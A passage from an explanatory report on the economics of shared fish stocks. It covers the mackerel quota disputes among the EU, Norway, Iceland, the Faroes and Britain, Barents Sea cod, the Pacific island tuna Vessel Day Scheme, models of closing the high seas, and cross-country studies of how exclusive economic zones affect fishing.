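| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 174 | about 390 | about 400 (expected) |

The states have not all agreed on a total catch since 2010, and catches have exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39%, and by 86% in 2018. This happened because governments set quotas that added up to more than the advice, not because they enforced them poorly. The catch has generally stayed close to the sum of the quotas or below it.

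### The mackerel move north-west

Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005, about 37,000 in 2007 and 112,000 in 2008. The northern waters from the Norwegian Sea to East Greenland supplied about 10% of all fleets' total mackerel catch in 2006 and almost half by 2014.

*Erläuterung des ICES Advice für 2026*, from Germany's fisheries research institute, the Thünen-Institut, links the change to a growing stock as well as a changing climate. Warmer water let mackerel feed farther north, and a stock that grew until 2014 needed more room. Fewer mackerel reached Iceland as the stock later shrank, which suggests that its size mattered a good deal. In 2025 one Icelandic company caught most of its 22,300-tonne quota in international waters and only a small part in Iceland's zone, according to FiskerForum's *Record mackerel season ends for Westman Islands company* (2025).

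Many other governments will face similar changes. In 2022 Juliano Palacios-Abrantes and colleagues projected that climate change would shift 23% of the stocks that cross national boundaries by 2030, and that 78% of the world's exclusive economic zones would contain at least one of the shifting stocks.

The EU, Norway and the Faroes had long divided the mackerel among themselves, and they admitted Iceland to the talks as a full party only in 2010. Iceland argued that mackerel gained hundreds of thousands of tonnes each summer feeding in its waters. The Faroese decided that their small share no longer matched the number of mackerel in their zone. They set themselves a much larger quota, and their catch rose from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. The EU and Norway accommodated neither of them, and in 2011 set themselves quotas totalling about 90% of the catch they considered safe.

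### Sanctions and the 2014 deal

Norway and the EU barred Icelandic boats from landing mackerel in their ports, and in August 2010 fishermen in the Scottish port of Peterhead stopped a Faroese trawler from unloading. In 2012 the EU passed a law that let it restrict trade with countries that allowed overfishing of a shared stock. The EU threatened Iceland with sanctions but never imposed them. In August 2013, over a similar dispute with the Faroes about herring, it banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel and closed its ports to the boats that caught them. Denmark, an EU member, then challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization on the islands' behalf. The EU lifted the sanctions a year after imposing them, once the Faroes had cut their herring quota.

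In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed how to divide the mackerel catch for five years. The EU got 49.3%, Norway 22.5% and the Faroes 12.6%, which left 15.6% for everyone else. The Faroes had taken about 2% of the catch in 2009, and gained their larger share by setting their own quotas for four years.

Iceland was not part of the deal and set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes, as IceNews' *Iceland sets mackerel quota* (2014) reported. Iceland, Greenland and Russia together took 26% of that year's catch. The three parties to the deal also contributed to the overfishing, because they had set the total at 1.24 million tonnes when ICES advised at most 1.011 million. They later extended the deal to the end of 2020, when Britain left the EU's common fisheries policy, and then let it lapse.

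Britain's departure from the EU split the largest share in two and closed British waters to Norwegian and Faroese mackerel boats. In 2021, Norway responded by raising its quota to 35% of the advised total, and the Faroes raised theirs to 19.6%. Norway's catch rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022. Norway, the Faroes and Britain reached a deal in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). The EU, Iceland and Greenland were not part of it.

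### Where the fish are and who caught them before

Governments mostly base their claims on where the fish live or on who has caught them in the past. A share based on location depends on how much of the stock is in each zone and for how long. If a zone holds 40% of the stock for half the year and 20% for the other half, its owner can claim 30%. But mackerel spawn in one zone, grow up in another and fatten in a third, and scientists cannot say which of these should count most. Past catches are easier to measure, but governments still have to choose which years to count, and any period that ended before 2006 would give Iceland almost nothing.

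Several governments have taken inconsistent positions on how to share fish stocks. Britain defended its cod fishing off Iceland in the 1970s by citing centuries of catches. In 2018, as it prepared to leave the EU, it said that shares should depend on where fish live. The EU now defends its "historical share" of the mackerel against countries with newer fisheries, but in its 1995 turbot dispute with Canada it relied on recent catches against Canada's older record. Norway has long favoured dividing fish by location, yet it joined the EU in resisting Iceland when the mackerel moved into Icelandic waters.

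Iceland has changed its argument too. In the 1990s its trawlers fished for cod in the Loophole, a pocket of high seas in the Barents Sea, though most of that stock lives in Norwegian and Russian waters. It later claimed mackerel because they were in its own zone. Fewer mackerel are there now, so Iceland's catches since 2007 probably support its claim better than the fish's presence in its zone does.

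If past catches count towards quota shares, a government has a reason to fish heavily before a deal. Suppose five years of extra fishing wins a state one more percentage point of an advised total catch of 700,000 tonnes. It can then catch 7,000 tonnes more every year for as long as the deal lasts. At a profit of $500 a tonne, that is $3.5 million a year, so the state gains even if the extra fishing only broke even. A state that holds back catches less and weakens its claim. The EU fishing lobby Europêche accuses other countries of using inflated quotas and partial deals to cement "illegitimate track records". The Faroes' share in 2014 suggests that the tactic can work.

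States can also stop accepting an agreed division when the fish move. A state accepts a share only if it expects to do better than by fishing alone. Once 100,000 tonnes of mackerel a year are within easy reach of its ports, a share of 15,000 tonnes is no longer enough. The states that are losing fish would have to give up part of their shares, and they can cite a signed agreement or a long fishing record as a reason to refuse. If the parties base shares on location alone, they have to renegotiate whenever the fish move.

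### The 2025 deal without the EU

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a 70% cut. It estimated that the spawning stock had fallen to 2.74 million tonnes, below the danger level of about 3.07 million, where scientists become less confident that the stock will produce enough young fish. Buyers had already put some pressure on the industry, and the fishery had lost its Marine Stewardship Council certification in 2019. After the new advice, the British supermarket Waitrose stopped selling its mackerel, according to Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*.

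That November the EU proposed a limit in line with the advice. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that most other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the RFMO for the region's high seas, opposed it. On 15 December Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on 299,010 tonnes. They took this number from ICES's list of options, which included the catch given by the usual formula for a stock below its target. ICES had advised a lower catch because 299,010 tonnes would leave a 57% chance of the stock still being below the danger level in 2027. The chance was 50% with the advised catch and 39% with no fishing.

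The four governments divided most of the total among themselves in the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway* (2025). The second column shows their shares after they traded quota with one another.

| | Share as a coastal state (%) | Share after quota trades (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24 | 26.40 |
| Britain | 25.36 | 30.55 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35 | 12.00 |
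| Iceland | 12.50 | 10.50 |
| Total | 79.45 | 79.45 |

Iceland's boats are allowed to catch much of their quota in Norwegian and Faroese waters, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Mackerel allocation for the 2025/2026 fishing year* (2026). This helps them now that there are fewer mackerel in Icelandic waters. The arrangement runs through 2028 and then continues unless a party gives a year's notice. The four parties also want scientists to update their report on mackerel distribution every year, partly as a basis for setting shares, so they are likely to keep arguing over where the fish are.

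The deal left about 20% for the EU, Greenland and Russia. The EU then based its own quotas on the four countries' total catch limit, although it had argued for a much lower one. The European Commission said it did not want to put EU fishers at a disadvantage. The coastal states' quotas came to about 108% of that limit, so if the four kept to their shares, the EU and Greenland claimed nearly 29%.

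Russia set itself another 22.5%, or 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). On 28 August 2026 a NEAFC rule capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Other NEAFC members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea. The European Commission justified the cap by saying that Russia's quota was nearly five times its 2004 level. Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation group, called the cap a "quota grab" in an interview with Inside Climate News, since Russia had historically caught 20–22% of the stock. ICES recorded Russian boats taking 7.5% of the total catch in 2004, 15% at their peak in 2019 and 9% in 2024, which fits neither claim. Even if Russian boats caught nothing in 2026, the other states' quotas would exceed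 the scientists' advice by about 85%.

### The advice for 2027

On 30 September 2026 ICES doubled its catch advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, and put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement showed that governments had been right to set a higher limit for 2026 (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). Hughes replied that the stock was still 72% smaller than in 2016 and that governments had come dangerously close to a collapse.

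The stock has improved less than the increase in ICES's advised catch suggests. The usual formula would have allowed 299,010 tonnes in 2026, but ICES applied a stricter test because the stock was below the danger level. The stock is no longer below that level, and dropping the test probably accounts for about 70% of the increase. The new figure is also 11% below the catch expected for 2026. Gatt agreed that the stock needed to recover further and that all the coastal states still had to agree on shares. They had held another round of talks in London two weeks earlier.

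The Norwegian scientists Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug told FiskerForum that the stock declined between 2013 and 2022 mainly because of a run of years with few young mackerel, though fishing above the scientific advice added to the decline. Europêche cites research suggesting that catches over the past decade could have been up to 30% higher on average if countries had followed the advice. As an industry lobby, Europêche has little reason to exaggerate the benefits of smaller quotas, but it also wants to blame other countries for the large ones. The stock would probably have shrunk anyway, but by less if governments had cut their quotas as quickly as scientists advised.

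### Two owners in the Barents Sea

Norway has managed cod with Russia much more successfully. It set up a joint fisheries commission with the Soviet Union in the mid-1970s, shortly before both countries claimed 200-mile zones. They agreed to set aside some of the Barents Sea cod for other countries and split the rest equally, and they still split it that way. They have continued to set quotas together since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

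Their record is far from perfect. For 2000 they set a quota of 390,000 tonnes when scientists had advised 110,000, and illegal fishing was widespread in the following years. They then adopted a rule for setting the catch, and ports began checking landings more strictly. The stock recovered, and the 2013 quota reached a million tonnes. The stock has since shrunk, but the two countries' scientists advise 312,667 tonnes for 2027. According to the Norwegian industry association Sjømat Norge, that is 16% more than their advice for 2026 and 10% more than the 2026 quota. The 2026 quota was only about 5% above the advice, while the mackerel quotas added up to more than double the scientific advice for mackerel.

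Because the cod have only two owners, each bears a large part of the damage from its own overfishing, as in the earlier worked example. The two countries also agreed on their shares before either had a record of catches in its new zone. Each also needs the other, because young cod grow up largely on the Russian side, while the larger, more valuable fish are mostly on the Norwegian side. Norway lets Russian boats catch big cod in its waters, which gives those boats less reason to catch small ones at home, so more young fish survive. Because each fleet can fish in both zones, the cod can cross the boundary without upsetting the agreed shares.

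Norway and Russia also found it easier to deal with newcomers. In 1999 they persuaded Iceland to stop fishing in the Loophole by giving it a small share of the cod inside their zones. Iceland has no coast on the Barents Sea, so its boats could reach only the edge of that stock. When mackerel moved into Iceland's own waters, its boats could catch more than 100,000 tonnes a year there, so the EU and Norway would have had to give up far more to satisfy it.

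## Pacific tuna: island states act together

Barents Sea cod had two main owners, but skipjack, the small tuna in most cans, swim through the zones of more than a dozen Pacific countries and the high seas between them. In the earlier worked example, ten states sharing a stock lose two thirds of the possible profit. When the island countries claimed their zones, they had few large ships, and fleets from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States took most of the catch. Each island government had a reason to sell access cheaply before the fish reached a neighbour, as governments do with sardinella off West Africa. Eight of these governments now sell access under a shared limit and at an agreed minimum price.

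### The American exception for tuna

The United States still wanted regional organisations, not coastal states, to regulate tuna, and its 1976 fisheries law left tuna out. This position had some logic, because no country can protect a tuna stock by limiting only the boats in its own waters. But as Barrett notes, the argument looked self-serving because American boats then caught most of their tuna off Chile, Ecuador and Peru.

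American owners grew tired of having their boats seized there and moved to the central and western Pacific, where the same dispute arose. Solomon Islands seized an American tuna ship, the *Jeanette Diana*, in 1984, and the United States banned imports of the country's fish. Kiribati sold fishing access to the Soviet Union the next year. American officials did not want Soviet ships in the region, and in 1987 the United States agreed to pay the islands for the right to catch tuna in their zones. It dropped the legal exception four years later.

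The island states had a stronger bargaining position than the South American states. In the eastern tropical Pacific, ships catch much of their tuna on the high seas, where they don't need a coastal state's licence. In the western and central Pacific, 86% of the 2025 tuna catch came from coastal states' waters (Vidal, Ruaia and Heather, *Overview of Tuna Fisheries in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean*, 2026), so a ship without a licence can't fish where most of the tuna is caught.

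The 1987 treaty is still in force. The two sides finished renegotiating it in June 2024, according to Scoop's *FFA Receives US$60 Million From The US Under Economic Assistance Agreement*, and the yearly American contribution has risen from $21 million to $60 million.

### How the Vessel Day Scheme works

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA) are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Their waters supply about half the world's tuna for canning, according to PINA's *Parties to the Nauru Agreement ministers meet for the 21st PNA ministerial* (2026). The parties first limited the number of purse seiners, and in 2007 began replacing that limit with one on fishing time, the Vessel Day Scheme. PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) contains the current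 rules.

Each year the members set how many days purse seiners may fish in their zones the following year. The limit has been about 44,000 days for a decade. The members divide the days among themselves using a confidential formula. It takes account of how much tuna each zone holds and where ships have fished in the past, according to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026). Each government sells its days to foreign fleets or gives them to ships based at home, and unused days expire at the end of the year.

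A ship between 50 and 80 metres long uses one day for each day it fishes, a longer ship one and a half days, and a shorter ship half a day. A day does not count if, for example, the ship has broken down or is heading straight to port with a full hold. Every ship carries an observer and reports its position by satellite at least once an hour. A country that exceeds its allocation by 100 days or more loses 120% of the excess the following year, so a country that oversells by 500 days loses 600.

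Officials can count a ship's fishing days while it is still at sea. To enforce a catch limit, they would need reliable weights for fish that ships often land in other countries. Kiribati tried a catch limit for longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, but found that monitoring it required a large investment. In 2019 Kiribati joined the PNA's separate day scheme for those ships.

Members can also transfer days to one another, which helps when the tuna move. Skipjack spread east into Kiribati's waters in El Niño years, when the central Pacific warms, and stay farther west, towards Papua New Guinea, in La Niña years. The catch in Kiribati's zone rose from about 402,000 tonnes in 2018 to 690,000 in 2019, and fell from 590,000 in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024. A country with few fish one year can sell its spare days to a country with many. The mackerel states have no comparable routine.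 Some of the smaller PNA members also pool days and auction them to buyers, who can fish in any of the pool's zones.

The minimum price keeps members from undercutting one another. A ship can often catch the same tuna in a neighbour's zone, so without a common minimum each government could win customers by charging a little less. RNZ's *PNA countries agree to crank up fees* reports that the PNA raised the minimum for foreign fleets from $6,000 to $8,000 a day, starting in 2015. Many fleets pay well above that.

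A high enough price also limits fishing by itself. In the earlier example, boats kept joining an open fishery until there were 400 and none made a profit. If the owner of the water charges each boat $400,000 a year, boats stop joining at 200 because the next one could not cover the fee. A sole owner would choose the same fleet size, and the fees total the full $80 million. At half that price, 300 boats would join and the fees would total only $60 million.

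### Closing the high-seas pockets

The islands' zones surround several patches of high seas, much as the American and Soviet zones surrounded the Donut Hole. In 2008 the PNA members made it a condition of their licences that purse seiners stay out of some of these patches. They had no right to arrest a foreign ship there, but they could refuse to let it fish in their zones, where most of the tuna were. Argentina cannot make the same threat to the squid fleet at Mile 201, because those ships do not hold Argentine licences.

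The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the RFMO for these waters, also closed two of the pockets from 2010. The table, from WCPFC's *Catch and Effort Data Summaries to Support Discussions on the Tropical Tuna* (2026), shows how many days purse seiners fished on the tropical high seas.

| Flag | 2009 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States | 6,379 | 699 | 322 |
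| PNA members | 1,516 | 254 | 2,742 |
| Philippines | 29 | 2 | 3,733 |
| Others | 1,995 | 469 | 460 |
| Total | 9,919 | 1,424 | 7,257 |

The Philippine figures for 2009 and 2010 leave out smaller domestic boats, some of which had fished in one of the pockets. The 2025 figures leave out 469 days by ships that the United States now counts under American Samoa. La Niña drew tuna west in 2010, away from the eastern high seas, so the closures may not have caused the whole drop.

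The closures moved fishing more than they reduced it. Between 2009 and 2010, purse seine fishing in the PNA's zones rose from about 33,000 days to 44,000, and the total for the whole region rose slightly. The fish were no better protected, but more of the ships were now fishing in waters where the islands could charge them.

Much of the high-seas fishing has since resumed under other flags. The WCPFC let a limited number of Philippine boats return to one pocket. It also caps the high-seas days of most distant-water fleets but exempts ships registered in small island states. Kiribati's ships alone fished there for 1,038 days in 2025.

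### What the islands earn

The PNA members' combined revenue from the scheme rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024, according to the Republic of Kiribati's report. Kiribati generally earned less than A$50 million a year from fishing licences before 2012, and A$210 million in 2024. The recovery of tuna prices in the early 2010s helped, but Kiribati's revenue also stayed high in years when ships caught less there.

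Because the islands sell fishing time, the buyers bear much of the risk of a poor catch. When the catch in Kiribati's zone fell by 56% in 2024, its licence revenue fell by only 2%. The government received about 13% of the value of the catch in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Both shares are higher than Belhabib and her colleagues estimated for West Africa, although their estimates include a large unreported catch.

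More recent figures suggest revenue has levelled off. PNA officials said in March 2026 that it was "being maintained" (PNA, 2026). *Pacific Power*, a report by the islands' joint fisheries agency (FFA), puts the region's licence and access fees at an average of $480 million a year over five years.

Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of three small atolls, managed its fishing days jointly with the PNA until the PNA expelled it from the scheme. It then lost more than 60% of its fishing revenue between February and June 2026 (Tawanakoro 2026). Purse seiners had fished in its waters for only 14 days in 2025, so much of its income probably came from days that ships used elsewhere.

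### Unsold days and better ships

The limit on days may no longer restrict anyone. PNA's *VDS Review*, which sets out the terms for an independent study due in 2027, says a significant share of days goes unused each year and several members have trouble selling theirs. The WCPFC counted about 32,700 days of fishing in the PNA's zones in 2025, roughly three quarters of the limit, though it defines a day somewhat differently. If buyers can get all the days they want, the price is the only part of the scheme that still limits fishing. The $8,000 minimum has not changed since 2015, and inflation has cut its real value by more than a quarter.

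The catch from a day of fishing can also rise as ships improve. Many crews now fish around floating rafts that attract tuna and carry sonar buoys, so they know where the fish are before they set out. If better equipment raised the catch per day by 2% a year, then after ten years 44,000 days would catch as much as 53,700 did at the start. The rules require members to act if this happens, for instance by limiting the size of ships or the use of rafts. But their annual reviews have not clearly shown whether it is happening. Across the region, purse seiners caught about 44 tonnes per day of fishing in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and swings of that size can easily hide a trend of 2% a year.

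Ships also don't use up any days when they fish in archipelagic waters, which lie between the islands of a single country. Fishing in the PNA's archipelagic waters grew from about 2,400 days in 2001 to 7,200 in 2025.

Pacific island countries now have the fastest-growing fleet. They had 167 purse seiners in 2025, the most ever, including some they charter. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had 163 in the region in 1992 and 70 in 2024. The regional total has still fallen, from 315 in 2014 to 245, so the islands have avoided the rapid fleet growth that followed enclosure in Iceland and New England.

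Island-based ships get better terms than foreign ones. Under a separate agreement, a ship sponsored by one PNA member can use that country's days in the other members' zones for an extra fee, and sometimes pays well below $8,000 a day. This brings jobs and investment to the sponsoring country. But a neighbour may be unable to sell its own days because the ships in its waters have already bought theirs elsewhere. Foreign owners can also get the discount by working through an island company. The PNA has therefore asked its reviewers whether this agreement is weakening demand for full-price days.

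The allocation formula can also discourage conservation. In 2015 Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, more than 400,000 square kilometres of ocean, to commercial fishing. Six years later it announced plans to reopen the area. The government blamed the closure for an 8% fall in demand for its permits and feared it would reduce the country's future share of days, according to Saving Seafood's *Kiribati moves to open Phoenix Islands Protected Area to fishing* (2021). Mackerel states that limited their catches also risked a smaller future share.

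Warming seas may eventually drive tuna out of the waters the scheme covers. The head of the islands' fisheries agency told the journalist Pita Ligaiula that tuna are moving east and into the high seas. In 2021 Johann Bell and colleagues projected that purse seine catches in the waters of ten Pacific island states would fall by about 20% on average by 2050 if greenhouse gas emissions are high. Trading days can compensate a member whose fish move to another member's zone, but not one whose fish move to waters where nobody needs to buy a day.

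### Why most tuna stocks are healthy

Just over 91% of the world's assessed tuna stocks are at sustainable levels, compared with 62.4% of all fish stocks, according to the FAO's 2026 review. The sustainable tuna stocks supply more than 99% of the catch from assessed tuna stocks (Wyke 2026, *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*). Scientists lack the data to properly assess many of the smaller tuna species. The FAO measures the number of fish, not the money they earn, so too many boats can still fish a sustainable stock, as they did with Alaska's halibut.

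Biology explains part of the difference. Skipjack, which made up 64% of the tuna catch in the western and central Pacific in 2025, can breed at about a year old and spawn all year in warm water. In the earlier worked example, if the stock grew twice as fast, reducing it to any given size would take twice as many boats. Skipjack would probably be in fair condition even under quite loose rules.

Bluefin tuna grow slowly and sell for very high prices, so their recovery is harder to attribute to biology. The Atlantic and Pacific stocks had both fallen to low levels before RFMOs tightened catch limits from about 2010, and both then grew strongly. The FAO also credits the tuna RFMOs with the worldwide improvement in tuna stocks. In December 2025 the WCPFC agreed on a management procedure for South Pacific albacore (RNZ 2025). Such a procedure sets in advance how fishing limits will change as the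 stock grows or shrinks, so governments have less to argue about in a bad year. But the WCPFC still receives inconsistent data from high-seas and longline fisheries, according to Ligaiula's summary of its annual report.

National zones explain less of the worldwide result. Skipjack are also in good condition in the eastern Pacific, where ships catch much of their tuna on the high seas and the coastal states have no common price for access. In the western Pacific, the clearest effect of the zones was on who received the money from fishing. The zones also gave the islands the power to limit fishing and to make foreign fleets carry observers, which improved the data the RFMO relies on.

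### Three models of closing the high seas

The islands' success in closing the pockets raises the question of whether governments should close all the high seas to fishing or divide them into national zones. Economists have reached opposite conclusions for tuna and similar stocks, mostly because they assume different fishing costs.

*Close the High Seas to Fishing?* (White and Costello, 2014) models a fish stock spread over ten national zones and the high seas, with 42% of its range inside the zones. Each country fishes to maximise its own profit. With the high seas open, the countries drive the stock down to a third of its most profitable size. Closing the high seas quadruples the number of fish there and raises the number inside the zones by 30%. The catch rises by 42% and profit more than doubles.

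The gain comes from fish that grow up in the closed high seas and then swim into the zones. White and Costello assume that fish are cheaper to catch where they are denser and that boats spend nothing on travelling. A fleet therefore loses little profit by giving up the high seas, provided enough fish come within reach. If less than about 10% of the fishery is inside the zones, too few fish come within reach, and closure lowers profit in their main version of the model. Countries also still compete for the fish that enter their zones, so profit under closure reaches only 68% of what full cooperation would bring.

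In Barrett's model of a circular ocean, with tuna spread evenly across it, the cost of travel matters more. A boat catches more by travelling farther, and sending it farther costs less than buying another boat. Suppose a boat costs $100,000 a year to own and another $100,000 to send across the ocean. If two countries divide the ocean in half, each boat costs $150,000 but reaches only half as many fish. The countries now need two boats, costing $300,000, to make the catch that one boat used to make for $200,000.

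A ban on high-seas fishing is worse still in this model. If each country's zone covers a quarter of the ocean and the rest is closed, a boat costs $125,000 and reaches a quarter of the fish, so the same catch takes four boats, which cost $500,000. Neither rule removes any country from the fishery. Barrett agrees with White and Costello that a ban would leave more fish in the sea, but finds that the extra cost of catching them would outweigh the benefit.

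Banzhaf (2026), in *Are Open Access Fisheries Really Preferable?*, shows that this result depends on the odd restriction that Barrett's boats can fish each stretch of water only once. If a boat can cross its half of the ocean twice, it costs $100,000 to own and $100,000 to run, and it catches as much as a boat that crosses the whole ocean once, so enclosure costs nothing extra. A ban would also be no more expensive if a boat could cross its quarter four times.

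With that change alone, open access and enclosure tie. To break the tie, Banzhaf assumes that boats fishing in the same place get in one another's way. Suppose one boat working a patch of sea catches 100 tonnes, two catch 160 between them, and each needs 70 tonnes to cover its costs. On the open sea, the second boat comes because its share is 80 tonnes. But it adds only 60 tonnes to the total catch, so the combined profit falls from the value of 30 tonnes to that of 20. A country that owned the patch would send one boat. With this kind of crowding, full enclosure is more profitable than open access or any mixture of the two.

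Banzhaf also has to simplify. In the final version of the model, boats cost nothing to own, which removes the expense that made a long range valuable in Barrett's model, and countries ignore their effect on the size of the whole stock. Neither model includes the cost of policing a boundary. Banzhaf points out that open access can be better where that cost is high enough, though satellite tracking has greatly reduced it.

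The models disagree about things researchers could measure, including how quickly tuna refill a place after ships have fished there. If this takes weeks, nearby ships reduce one another's catches, as Banzhaf and White and Costello assume. If it takes only days, Barrett's assumption is closer to the truth. Ships' daily catch records and satellite positions could show whether a ship catches less when others have just fished the same water, after allowing for ships' tendency to gather where fish are plentiful.

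Researchers could also compare the costs of similar ships in the same season, some free to follow tuna across several zones and others confined to one. If the confined ships spend much more per tonne, Barrett is right that range is valuable. The terms of the PNA's own review describe the island-based ships that can move between zones as using their days very efficiently, which hints at the same conclusion. When an El Niño carries the tuna to Kiribati, a ship confined to Papua New Guinea's waters gains little by searching them again.

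Evidence from existing closures is mixed on how many fish leave a protected area. In 2022 Sarah Medoff and colleagues found that catch rates for yellowfin tuna rose by 54% near the edge of a very large protected area around the north-western Hawaiian islands. In 2023 John Hampton and colleagues used models of tuna movement to estimate the effect of large closures, including the one around the Phoenix Islands, and found very little benefit for skipjack and bigeye across the region.

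The effects of a high-seas ban may also vary by region. In the western Pacific, most of the tuna catch comes from coastal states' waters, so a ban would leave most of the competition in place. Among purse seiners, it would mainly displace Philippine and island-flagged ships, not the rich countries' fleets that White and Costello expected to lose. A ban could achieve more in the eastern Pacific, where ships catch a much larger share of their tuna on the high seas.

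Barrett describes an arrangement in which coastal states shut out distant fleets, let one another's boats fish throughout their waters and limit the total catch. This would do better than either open seas or closed national zones. The PNA has part of this arrangement in place. It charges distant fleets instead of excluding them, lets island-based ships cross its internal boundaries and limits fishing days instead of tonnes caught.

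## What studies of many fisheries find

A single case cannot show how a fishery would have fared without a national zone. Iceland's cod declined after the foreign trawlers left, but they might have declined faster if the trawlers had stayed. Economists have tried to address this by comparing hundreds or thousands of stocks at once. They mostly agree that boats fish a stock harder when several countries share it than when one country controls it. The evidence that declaring a zone helps by itself is much weaker.

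### Lobsters, tuna and secure ownership

A 200-mile zone gives a country firm control of its lobsters, which barely move, but much less control of tuna that may soon be off another coast. Noack and Costello (2022), in *Credit Markets, Property Rights, and the Commons*, used this difference to estimate the effect of ownership. If control reduces fishing, fishing for lobsters should fall more than fishing for tuna after a country declares its zone. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of ownership from that of fuel prices or a recession, which would affect both.

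One study used records for 4,692 stocks of 772 species in 130 countries from 1960 to 2012. For each stock, it compared the share of the fish caught each year with the share that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The size of the catch alone would have been misleading, because it can fall either when boats fish less or when the fish run out.

Their index of how securely a country owns a stock is zero until the country has a zone. After that it is

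security = R^M,

where R is the share of the species' worldwide range inside the zone and M depends on how far the species moves. M is 0 for immobile shellfish, 0.2 for tuna and sharks, and 0.1 for other fish. The American zone contains about 16% of the range of the Caribbean spiny lobster and 1% of the range of yellowfin tuna. The lobster scores 1, which means fully secure ownership, and the tuna about 0.4.

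In their main estimate, Noack and Costello find that moving from open access to fully secure ownership cut the share of the stock caught by 32%. The reduction was 56% when they compared only species within the same country and year, and 59% when they used a method that corrects for countries declaring their zones at different times. When they ignored how secure a zone made ownership of each species, they found no measurable effect of having a zone.

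These percentages are too high, because the estimates are differences on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they are falls of about 28%, 43% and 45%. The error is obvious in an appendix, which lists a 149% cut in the tonnage of fishing fleets from secure ownership, although a fleet can't shrink by more than 100%. Other versions of the main estimate range from just over 10% to just over 50%, and some of the smallest could be due to chance. The journal version, Noack and Costello (2024), reaches the same general conclusion.

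Fleets were 38% smaller where ownership was secure, or roughly a third smaller after the same correction. This evidence is weaker because the data cover only the 27,132 ships still working in 2022, not those already scrapped. Noack and Costello also judged ownership by fishing gear and counted all purse seiners as high-seas ships, although those in the western Pacific fish mostly inside national zones.

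The finding that a zone alone changes nothing is also uncertain. Most countries declared their zones within a few years of one another, so the zones' effect is hard to separate from the effects of other worldwide changes at the time.

Displaced boats could also distort the comparison. Suppose fishing for lobsters falls by 20% and some of the excluded boats switch to tuna, where fishing rises by 10%. Lobster fishing then falls by 27% relative to tuna fishing, although ownership reduced it by only 20%. Such displacement would help explain why zones appear to have little effect on average but a large effect on the species they secure.

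Noack and Costello, who were mainly interested in credit, found that a 1% increase in lending to private business raised the share of the stock caught by 0.16% where ownership was insecure and lowered it by 0.29% where ownership was secure. Easier credit helps people buy boats, but lower interest rates also make it more worthwhile to leave fish to grow, provided that the same owner can catch them later. In Iceland and New England, cheap loans enlarged the fleets even though the state controlled the fish, because the borrowers did not own the stock.

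### Enforcement at home

Noack and Costello allow for this in their theory with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a country's fishers take account of the future cost of today's fishing. At 1, they fish as a sole owner would, and at 0, they fish as if under open access, even if the country controls the whole stock.

Nobody can observe that number directly, so Noack and Costello used the World Bank's index of the rule of law, rescaled from 0 to 1. In 2012 Mexico scored 0.44 and the United States 0.90. Multiplying each country's security of ownership by its score gives 0.44 for Mexico's lobsters and 0.90 for American lobsters, although both are equally secure against foreigners. With this combined measure, the estimated effect of full security rose from 28% to about 42% (corrected percentages).

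Ownership therefore seems to reduce fishing more where the state can make its own citizens obey the rules. But the index begins in 1996, so Noack and Costello had to apply its earliest values to the 1970s and 1980s, when most zones began. It also measures government in general, not fisheries policy. Canada, for example, has strong courts and a capable civil service, but its ministers set the northern cod quota far too high.

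Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, studied what happens when governments divide the fish among private owners. Using more than 50 years of data on 800 species in 170 national zones, they found that private rights made a stock less likely to collapse. The effect was stronger when owners could trade their rights, when the country protected ownership well, and when the fish were valuable and bred quickly.

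Governments may give private rights to fisheries that are already in trouble or to those that are easiest to manage. Isaksen and Richter dealt with this partly by comparing changes in fisheries with and without private rights. They also used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a fishery gets private rights but should not otherwise affect its fish. Both methods gave broadly the same answer.

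When Noack and Costello simulated fully secure ownership of every fish stock in the world, the share of stocks that boats were fishing too hard fell only from 54% to 46%.

### Whether foreign ships stay out

A zone can give a country control only if foreign ships respect it, and no navy can watch a boundary hundreds of miles offshore all the time. Englander (2021) tested whether foreign ships respect these zones in a chapter of *Empirical Essays on Natural Resource Exploitation*, first published as an article in 2019. Depth, temperature and plankton growth are the same on both sides of the 200-mile line, so without the law, ships should fish about as much just inside it as just outside. Any sudden drop in fishing at the line is therefore probably due to the zone.

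The data came from tracking signals that broadcast ships' positions and identities. Englander counted hours of fishing from 2012 to 2016 in strips one kilometre wide, out to 50 km on each side of the line, and used each ship's flag and the published access agreements to classify it as domestic, licensed or unauthorised.

Unauthorised foreign ships fished 81% less just inside the boundary of an exclusive economic zone than just outside it. Domestic ships fished 43% more just inside, and licensed foreign ships 25% more.

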